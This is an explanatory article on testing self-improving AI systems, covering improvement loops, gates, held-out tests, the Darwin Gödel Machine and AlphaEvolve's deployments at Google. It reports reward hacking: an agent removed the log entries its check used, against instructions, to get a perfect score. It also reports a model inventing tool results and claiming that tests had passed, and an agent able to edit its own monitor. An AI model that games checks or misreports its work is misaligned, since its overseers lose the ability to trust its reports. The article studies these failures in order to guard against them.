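# Testing self-improving AI systems in controlled prototypes before wider deployment

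## What it means to test an improvement loop in a prototype

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of another AI system. The idea came decades before any machine could attempt it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to I. J. Good, a mathematician who argued in 1966 that a machine able to design more capable successors could set off an "intelligence explosion", and to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of the survey. In 2003 Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will be useful.

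Engineers now routinely build parts of this with large language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them posted in 2026. The systems in those papers revise their own answers, train on data they generated, rewrite the software around them and, in some cases, carry out AI research.

When a self-improving system keeps a change, that change affects everything it does afterwards, even if it was a mistake. Before letting the system maintain a live product or help train the next model, a developer can test it in a prototype with an inexpensive model, a known set of tasks, and firm limits on what it can access or change. How much the prototype can show about the full-scale system depends on how the developer built the prototype and what they measured.

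### A loop small enough to follow

An improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which a system proposes a change to an AI system, tests it, and keeps or discards it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) gives a very small example of proposing and testing a change. A small open language model, Qwen3-4B, answers 180 reasoning questions by following a three-line "playbook" that tells it to think briefly, finish with a line beginning "Answer:", and give the option letter for multiple choice. It gets 79.4% right and 37 wrong. The same model then receives one of its wrong answers together with the correct one, writes a short diagnosis, and writes a new playbook, which a program scores on the same 180 questions. This first study stopped after single edits. To be an improvement loop, it would need a rule that keeps a new playbook only if it scores higher, and it would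 need to repeat the process from the winning playbook.

The rule would have discarded many rewrites, since only 4 of the 27 working ones beat the original playbook. The average rewrite scored 19.0 percentage points lower than the original. More than half of the newly wrong answers failed because the model ran out of room or used a format the scorer did not recognise, as the rewrites had often disturbed the line about length and format. With more room and less strict scoring, the average loss shrank to 9.8 points.

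Every loop of this kind has the same few parts. The proposer suggests changes; here it is the model acting as editor. The target is whatever the loop changes, here the playbook. The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a change, here the score plus the keep-if-higher rule. Other papers call the gate a verifier, certifier or evaluator. A record holds each version with its score, and a budget caps the number of attempts and the computing each may use. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) adds a step for choosing which candidate to build on next, which matters once there are many. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, splits the cycle into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation.

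Gates reject most proposed changes, even when the proposer has useful feedback. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents revise their skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task. When the feedback included failures, 44 of 267 candidate revisions set a new best score on the validation questions, compared with 11 of 121 when it contained only successes.

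An improvement loop can target more than text files. Ren and colleagues divide an agent into a foundation model and a scaffold (also commonly called a harness) of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights, but changing the weights can improve performance on many tasks at once.

### Who reviews a change

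Chen, Wang and Qu sort loops by who validates an improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes one such system, which drafts patches and playbooks from past work. A person must approve each draft before it becomes reusable guidance.

In a human-on-the-loop system, the gate runs automatically, while people audit outcomes and control release. *CARE* (2026) applies this arrangement to customer-service agents. The system automatically reviews its past cases, traces errors and trains the model, but a new version must pass evaluation and deployment gates before it reaches production.

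A closed loop has no human review. For example, in *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) built an autonomous mode that takes a research agent from a one-paragraph goal to a finished report without a human step.

According to Chen, Wang and Qu, nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle group. The sorting is rough because it relied mainly on keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts, with corrections by a single annotator. It also covers AI companies' internal practice only where the companies publish it.

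Whether the loop can change its own gate is a separate question from who reviews it. The same survey uses "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator, and "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change the criteria or the improvement mechanism. A loop can therefore be bounded without any review, and it can drift despite weekly human audits if the standard it is judged by changes between them.

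### Why a rising score is not enough

The gate rarely measures what the designers want. They want a model that reasons well, but the gate counts matches with an answer key. That count is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the real aim, and it can rise even if the model's reasoning does not improve.

Luck is one cause. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens when every proposal is useless. Suppose each score equals the same true ability plus an independent random error, and the gate accepts any proposal that beats the current best. Counting the starting system as the first score, the *i*-th score has a chance of 1/*i* of being the highest so far. With *N* proposals the expected number of acceptances is therefore

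1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1),

which comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The score climbs as well. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected apparent gain after 99 useless proposals is 2.51σ. On a 180-question test with about 79% correct, σ from the sampling of questions is roughly 3 points, so the loop would appear to have gained about 7.5 points for nothing. Real errors are seldom independent, because every candidate faces the same questions, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer the result as a reference point and not as a bound on real loops.

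The remedy is a held-out test, whose questions and results must not be used to write proposals, accept them, or choose which version to report. In the example above, the expected gain on such a test is correctly zero. In a second study, Rong He split the questions into 180 to draw failures from, 180 for choosing between candidates and 240 for the final score. A held-out test becomes less reliable with use, because each decision based on its result makes the test slightly more a part of the loop.

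The other cause is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The model need not intend this, because the gate keeps any shortcut it rewards, even one the proposer found by chance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judgement of its answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20. Judges built on models from other companies or model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Fresh questions would not have exposed the problem if a similar judge had marked them, so a held-out test also needs a grader that does not share the gate's errors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows in a formal model that, over any number of rounds, every accepted update can raise the measured score while the true score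 falls.

### What makes a prototype controlled

"Controlled prototype" has no agreed definition. Here it means a limited version of an improvement loop, run to learn about a wider deployment. The loop has a fixed boundary, a gate it cannot change, a budget, a record and a means of rollback. The boundary limits what the loop can read, change, spend and reach. Rollback returns a system to a stored earlier version. Promotion is the decision to move a change into production, where the system serves real users or takes part in real model development.

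The playbook experiment comes close to this, and it also shows how much depends on what the model is allowed to edit. In the second study, Rong He moved the instructions about answer length and format out of the text that the model could edit. Rewrites of the sound playbook then lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the condition, compared with 19.0 points for the earlier rewrites. The studies also differed in numerical precision, question sets and playbook layout, so moving the instructions cannot explain the whole improvement. Still, a good part of the earlier loss probably came from letting the model edit one fragile line.

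A sandbox only isolates a program from files, networks or machines that it could harm. Ganesan's local sandboxes have no network access and a read-only root file system, but the scoring, the budget and the version history sit in a separate component that the agent cannot write to. Without that component, a loop could rewrite its own scorer and make the results worthless, even if the sandbox kept it from doing harm.

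A benchmark run scores one fixed system. It has no proposer and keeps no changes, though a loop can use a benchmark inside its gate. A staged rollout gives a new version to a small share of real users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong, so any mistakes affect people who depend on the product. A developer might use a prototype to decide whether a change is ready for a rollout, but it is then an open question whether the prototype's result transfers to different data, models, scale or conditions.

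### Four claims that a test might support

"The loop works" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be silent on the others. Chen, Zhu and Zheng match each claim to the measurement it needs. Their scheme, in the terms used so far, looks like this:

| Claim | Measurement it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The final product is better | Starting and final system on a held-out test, with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets | A higher proxy score; a count of accepted changes |
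| Gains accumulate over rounds | Held-out scores for each retained version, on one fixed test | A single held-out score at the end |
| The system has become better at improving | Earlier and later proposers applied to the same starting system with the same budget, then held-out scores for what they produce | A better final product; the mere ability to edit the proposer |
| Improvement is accelerating | The same comparison of proposers, repeated over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost | A few rounds of fast-rising scores |

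They list repeatability as a separate claim. Supporting it requires at least two independent reruns of the whole loop from the same starting point, because a single run may have succeeded because of one lucky edit.

A better product does not by itself show that the loop caused the improvement. Drawing many candidates from the starting system and keeping the best might have produced the same gain, so the loop needs to be compared with that method at equal compute. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hold the evaluation budget fixed for every agent their loop produces, so that a gain reflects a better algorithm rather than more computing. Rong He's eight-step loops ended at about the same average held-out accuracy as GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser with a matched budget.

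Testing the loop also requires a comparison without real feedback, in which the proposer sees either no results or shuffled ones. The evidence on whether feedback helps is mixed. In Rong He's first study, rewrites made without any evidence lost 35.4 points on average, against 19.0 for rewrites that followed a real failure. When the playbook contained three planted bad rules, rewrites lost 12.4 points without feedback and gained 5.4 with it. The no-evidence groups had only three and four rewrites. But Rong He also reports that *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt optimisation works about as well with deliberately wrong feedback.

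Selection can raise scores substantially without help from feedback. Rong He simulated a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, using random edits that were on average neither good nor bad. The median best score across simulations was 0.51, and the real run reached 0.50. The simulation took its settings from the same run, so it shows only that selection could have been sufficient. Some of the random edits were real improvements, unlike the useless proposals in the calculation above, so the gain in the product may be real even if the proposer learned nothing from its failures.

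Testing whether improvements accumulate requires examining the result of each round. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) followed agents that repeatedly revised a model's training data. In 10 of 24 settings, the first candidate remained the best. In 23 settings, the agents continued after reaching their best score, and 18 of these ended with a weaker candidate. Reporting only each run's best score would have hidden both results. The agents also used these scores to select candidates, so the scores do not show how much of the progress would hold up on a held-out test.

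The recursive claim is that a system has become better at improving, and this is hard to test because the proposer and the system it works on usually change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any proposer would raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8, because the second has more to fix. If the old proposer worked on the first system and the new proposer worked on the second, the new one would look better by 0.7, although the two proposers are equally good. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that a successor can score higher through accumulated experience.

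The swap test therefore gives the original and revised proposers identical starting systems and equal budgets. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends freezing both proposers first, reporting the difference with its uncertainty, and checking that the revised proposer produces a gain and not just a smaller loss. Srikanth and colleagues ran such a comparison, which they call an ignition test, between an agent that their loop had discovered and the human-engineered original. With three runs each, the two sides ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the result inconclusive. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the full design in only 4 of 26 studies that claimed a better proposer.

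A more common design compares a loop whose proposer can change with one whose proposer stays fixed. In *SelfSearch* (2026), fixing the proposer lowered average success on software repair tasks by 1.7 percentage points with one model and 2.9 with another. This is some evidence that letting the proposer change helps over a whole run, but it does not isolate the proposer's skill, because the two loops soon have different systems to work on.

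Showing that improvement is accelerating would require a series of swap tests in which the advantage grows. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that dividing a final score by the number of rounds does not give a rate of improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. They do not find that the literature shows improvement reliably accelerating.

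### Five questions for every case

Published improvement loops differ in almost every respect, and what they improve ranges from a few lines of instructions to the scheduling of data centres. Asking the same five questions about each loop makes them comparable.

1. What could the loop change? A prompt, a code base and a model's weights differ in how far an error can spread and how hard it is to find.
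2. Who or what judged the changes? The judge may be a person, a test program or another model, and it matters whether the loop had any means of altering it.
3. What could the loop reach? This covers files, networks, money and other people's systems, including any that the designers left open by mistake.
4. How could someone undo a change? Stored versions give an operator something to restore, but *Autogenesis* (2026), which proposes a protocol for self-evolving agents, warns that they do not guarantee safe behaviour and that actions outside the system may be irreversible.
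5. What did anyone test outside the loop? The answer may be a held-out test, a different model, a live product, or nothing.

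## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code in a sandbox

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own source code and keeps every working version. It is named after the Gödel machine, which uses proofs instead of tests to justify changes to its code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware, what is known about its environment and the utility it should maximise. Part of the program searches for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

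Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and a real machine has limited time and memory for finding proofs. This rules out nearly every change to an agent built on a language model. A new testing tool might help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another, and nobody can prove from axioms which will happen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a trial, in which the changed agent attempts a set of programming tasks. A trial is practical, but it only gives evidence about the tasks it includes.

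### A simpler loop from the same year

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, April 2025) describes an agent that works on the same principle. The best version so far looks through the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code. Benchmark scores count for half of each version's ranking, and cost and running time count for a quarter each.

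The agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The rise was uneven, with scores of 38% after 4 rounds, 27% after 8, 47% after 9, 27% again after 13 and 53% after 14. Luck probably accounts for some of the gain, because 53% was the highest of 16 scores and a score near 50% on 50 tasks has a sampling error of about 7 points. Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement on mathematics and science questions, which the reasoning model inside the agent already answered well on its own.

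A language model also monitored each run and could cancel an agent that was stuck or had strayed from its task. However, the agent could edit this overseer along with the rest of its code, so the overseer was not a fixed safeguard.

### One cycle of the loop

Zhang and colleagues start from a deliberately plain agent. A language model receives a code repository and a problem description, and it has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The archive holds all working versions and at first contains only this agent. Each run produces 80 new agents.

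The cycle begins with the choice of a parent. If an agent solves a share *α* of its test tasks and has *n* working children, its weight is

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.27, while one that solves 50% and already has four working children has a weight of 0.10. The loop is therefore more likely to build on the weaker agent, because it has explored that agent less. Even the original agent, at 20%, keeps a small chance. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the selection.

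A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses why the parent failed a task. It reads the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. It then proposes one improvement, written as an issue for a software engineer. Its instructions require a change to general coding ability and rule out fixes for a particular repository.

The parent receives this issue as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the repository. The edited copy is the child.

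Testing happens in stages because running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. Each child first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and a child that passes gets another 50. If it solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts a further 140. Runs on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, use a shorter version of this procedure.

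Finally, the child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. Its score then determines how often the loop builds on it. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. The best agent's lineage twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent, so a rule that kept only higher-scoring children would have cut that lineage off.

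### What stayed fixed, and what contained the run

The loop could change the agent's Python code, including its tools, prompts and workflow. The language models' weights and the benchmark were fixed, and the agent had no access to the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues also include "evaluation harnesses" in the scope of self-modification, but in their published algorithm an agent edits only its own codebase.

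Every agent ran in an isolated sandbox with a time limit and restricted network access, and it could not modify the host machine. The archive recorded each version's parent, score and code changes from that parent, so the researchers could inspect any edit or return to an earlier version. They monitored the changes, but nobody had to approve each one. They did not deploy any of the resulting agents in real development work.

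The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to meeting the definition of a controlled prototype. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

### Scores before and after

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain shrank from 24.0 points to 16.5, as one would expect after selecting an agent on a small sample.

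There was no similar check for SWE-bench. The 200 tasks used for the most thorough scoring also determined the ranking of the leading agents, so they were not a held-out test. They also covered a narrow range, since 153 came from one project, the web framework Django.

The improvements are ordinary engineering. The agent became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace one passage without overwriting the rest. It also began retrying when its answer was empty or changed only test files. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had another model pick the best. OpenHands, an open-source agent built by hand, had already reached about the same level, solving 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same language model.

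Making several attempts at a task also takes more computing than making one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, and they did not keep the cost per task equal across agents. Part of the 30-point gain may therefore come from spending more on each task.

### How much came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one part of the loop removed at a time. In one version, the original agent made every edit, so the proposer never improved. The best scores in this version were 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. Its gain on SWE-bench was 19 points, compared with 30 for the full loop.

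One version of the loop kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. It reached 23.0% on SWE-bench, 3 points above the starting score, and stayed at the starting score of 14.0% on Polyglot. Another version kept the archive but always built on the best agent so far, much as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does, and reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot. Being able to return to less successful versions seems to have mattered at least as much as improving the agent that proposes the changes.

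These comparisons are suggestive, but the budgets were unequal. Although every run had the same number of iterations, the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the fixed-proposer and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. The scores may also come from different numbers of tasks, because an agent had to exceed 40% on the first 60 before it attempted all 200. Three runs of the full loop on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result was repeatable, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench.

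The most direct sign of a better proposer is that 51.3% of children could still edit code in the full loop, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. This comparison is not a swap test, though, because the two proposers were soon editing different programs. Rong He's simulation is another reason for caution, since random edits and selection reached about the same best score as the real run.

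The claim that the agent gets better at improving itself also depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at self-modification. Zhang and colleagues expect this because self-modification is a coding task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, relies less on an agent's own score. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), it chooses the next agent to build on based on the performance of each candidate and all its descendants.

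### Results under other models and tasks

Zhang and colleagues next changed the language model or the benchmark and compared the original agent with the evolved one. The SWE-bench runs had used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The Polyglot runs had used it for self-modification and OpenAI's o3-mini for solving tasks.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
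| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The strongest evidence of general improvement is the transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot. The agent evolved on SWE-bench had not seen any Polyglot tasks during its search, yet it doubled the original agent's score there and came close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Its improvements must therefore extend beyond fixing Django issues.

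Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The Claude models gained little more than one point on Polyglot, which hardly supports Zhang and colleagues' view that these results show the improvements generalise. The Polyglot agent may have gained features that helped o3-mini but did little for models that already scored above 30% in the original harness. Improvements transferred better between programming languages. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on all of its languages.

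### A perfect score that fixed nothing

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to fix a fault. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result without running the tool. It might report that all tests had passed when none had run. An automatic check scored the agent's logs from three SWE-bench tasks for signs of this, with a maximum score of 2.

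Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but still had the fault. It had removed the log entries that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The researchers could see this because the archive had stored the exact edit.

They had hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself, and they saw such shortcuts more often without this precaution. Hiding the code was not enough, because the check relied on logs that the agent itself produced and could alter. This is a reason to keep the records as well as the grader out of the agent's reach, as in Ganesan's research agent.

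The main SWE-bench run also had a possible shortcut. When o1 suggested improvements, it saw the private tests, so it could have passed on details that helped an agent satisfy them without becoming a better programmer. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

### What the 2026 audit changes

All the SWE-bench scores above rely on the assumption that an agent passes a task's tests if and only if it has solved the problem. The benchmark seemed a reasonable choice in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable, human-validated subset of an earlier benchmark, and three experts had reviewed each problem.

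OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a closer review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required implementation details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

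The other problem was contamination, as models had seen the benchmark during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better, though OpenAI's own model had also memorised answers.

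The 59.4% comes from problems that OpenAI chose because they were difficult for its model, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, and there may be more among those OpenAI did not examine. OpenAI does not report how many of the flawed problems were among the 200 used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine, but at least four of the tasks it discusses were, including a Django task whose tests require a parameter that the description does not ask for.

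The audit makes 50.0% hard to interpret as a level of ability, because some of the failures may have been correct solutions and some of the successes may have drawn on memory. The figure is also long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, since the best reported score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later self-improving agents at 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task subset, but they used different language models, so their scores can't be used to tell which loop works better.

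The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is less vulnerable to these problems. Both agents used the same frozen model, so any memorised fixes were available to both, and a test that rejects correct solutions would usually count against both. Neither problem would easily produce a 30-point difference, but both could have affected it. A harness that makes several attempts gives a model more chances to recall a fix, and a search guided by flawed tests may favour habits that happen to satisfy them. The audit covered newer models, so it does not show how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorised.

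Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They thought SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data, and chose Polyglot partly because it was less likely to be. OpenAI's audit did not cover Polyglot. The rise on Polyglot from 14.2% to 30.7%, and the 28.9% scored there by the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench, are therefore now better evidence of real improvement than the SWE-bench result.

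## AlphaEvolve: from a scheduling simulator to Google's data centres

Google has deployed the products of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve runs a loop similar to that of Zhang and colleagues, who did not deploy any of their evolved agents. It wrote a rule that helps decide which machine in Google's data centres runs which job. It also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses.

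AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it, provided that a computer can score the result. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it does not rewrite its own code. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) also reports mathematical results, such as a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Anyone can check the mathematical results, but readers have to trust Google's figures for its own data centres and training runs, because only Google could measure those effects.

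### How the loop works

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the only blocks that the loop may edit. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs the program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The user can also add background material, such as equations or research papers.

In each cycle, AlphaEvolve draws one program as the parent and several others as inspiration from a database of earlier programs, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator scores the new program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores enter the database.

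The version described in the white paper used two models as proposers. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many suggestions quickly, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. The loop can also revise the instructions in its prompts, so part of the proposer can change during a run.

The database has much the same purpose as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. It keeps separate populations of programs and preserves different kinds of solution, so that one early success does not crowd out the rest. To test whether building on earlier results helped, Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same initial program every time. Performance fell clearly on two mathematical tasks, with three runs each. They report no such comparison for the work on Google's infrastructure, where repeated attempts from the original program might also have found something useful.

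### The scheduling problem

Borg, Google's cluster manager, assigns incoming jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are free, it cannot accept another job and those processors stay idle. Engineers call such leftovers stranded resources. Avoiding them is a form of the bin-packing problem, in which items of different sizes must fit into as few containers as possible. Borg also has to place each job as it arrives, with no information about the jobs that will follow.

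Borg first works out which machines could run a job. A scoring function then ranks those machines, and the job goes to the highest-scoring one, subject to some other objectives. AlphaEvolve could change only this scoring function, so a bad function might waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

The loop started from the function that Borg used in production. This was a strong baseline because, as *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) describes, Borg's scoring was already designed to reduce gaps in resource use.

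### The rule it found

Let *c* be the share of a machine's free CPU that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The new rule gives the machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The sum of the last two terms is 2 when the shares are equal and grows without limit as the shares move apart. These terms therefore penalise any machine on which the job would use a much larger share of one resource than of the other. The first two terms favour machines with more room, but they never add up to more than 2, so a serious imbalance outweighs them.

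A job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, for example, would rank three machines as follows:

| Free before the job | *c* | *m* | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cores, 160 GB | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.1 | 38 cores, 152 GB |
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| 20 cores, 10 GB | 0.10 | 0.80 | −9.0 | 18 cores, 2 GB |

The last machine has plenty of cores, but placing the job there would leave 18 cores and only 2 GB of memory free, a combination few jobs could use. On either of the other two machines, the job would leave free CPU and memory in the same proportion as before.

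### From the simulator to the live fleet

Each candidate in this search had to pass testing in a simulator of Google's data centres. The simulator used historical snapshots of the jobs and available capacity across the fleet, so a poor candidate wasted only the computing needed to test it.

The team then tested the winning rule on recent workload and capacity data that the search had not used. The recent data made this a demanding test, because a scheduling rule has to work on jobs that arrive after it is designed. The new rule beat the existing one, and Google deployed it across its entire fleet.

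Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the release confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for more than a year by May 2025. An early version of AlphaEvolve had found it.

The white paper omits some details that would help an outsider judge the transfer. It does not give the gain that the simulator predicted, so it is unclear how closely the simulated and real results agreed. It does not explain how the team separated the rule's effect from other changes in the fleet, which matters when the effect is under 1%. It also does not describe a staged rollout or name who approved the release.

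### Why a short rule was easier to approve

The team could have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error where to place jobs. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's code performed better, though they publish no scores for the comparison. They also preferred the code because engineers could interpret and debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily.

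The whole function is seven lines long, and its score depends only on four numbers, which describe what the job needs and what the machine has free. A reviewer can calculate the result for any case by hand and look for inputs that would cause trouble. The published version would divide by zero for a job that requested no CPU, so a reviewer would want to check whether the surrounding code prevents this.

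A neural network could have a similar weakness, but engineers would probably have to test many cases to find it. Fixing it might mean retraining the network, which could change its decisions in other cases. With the short rule, engineers could add a line and know exactly which scores would change.

Google needed the simulator and later measurements to establish that the rule saves 0.7%, because reading the rule does not reveal the saving. Google also uses learned models in Borg where it can confine them to a limited role. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes a system that predicts how long virtual machines (software computers that share physical hardware) will keep running. Borg feeds these predictions into an existing scoring function, which still produces the ranking.

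### Speeding up Gemini's training

The second deployment affected the development of AI itself. Training a model like Gemini involves a huge number of matrix multiplications, which specialised programs called kernels carry out on Google's TPU chips. A kernel divides each large multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else the kernel has to do. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size.

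AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for dividing the kernel's work, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. The rule controlled only this division, so a bad candidate would slow the kernel but not change the mathematical operation. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half for the search and kept the other half for testing.

The new rule, which Google put into production, made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' version and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The white paper does not give a separate figure for the test half, so the 23% may include shapes that the search had optimised for. Google reports that the search took days of automated experiments. The white paper compares this with several months of engineering work, while Google DeepMind's announcement compares it with weeks.

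With this change, Gemini models had helped to reduce Gemini's training time, but only by 1%. If that saving came entirely from the 23% speed-up, the kernel had accounted for about 5% of training time, so even eliminating that time entirely would have saved only about 5%.

A faster kernel shortens the same training run but does not make the next model better at proposing kernels. Any gain in ability depends on how the developers use the time saved. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months. They suggest that training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds could strengthen this feedback, but had not done so.

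### Where people came in

People chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and decided which blocks of code the loop could edit, which could be a large part of the work. The white paper's acknowledgements name five people who jointly led the scheduling project and three more who made significant contributions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

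People also did more of the checking when an edit could make a program incorrect. In one project, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. A mistake in a chip is hard to correct after manufacture, so the proposal had to pass verification, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Google's standard design tools independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the practical gain was limited.

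AlphaEvolve also edited low-level code for attention, a central operation in language models, and made one kernel 32% faster. An automatic check compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs. Because random inputs can miss rare errors, human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

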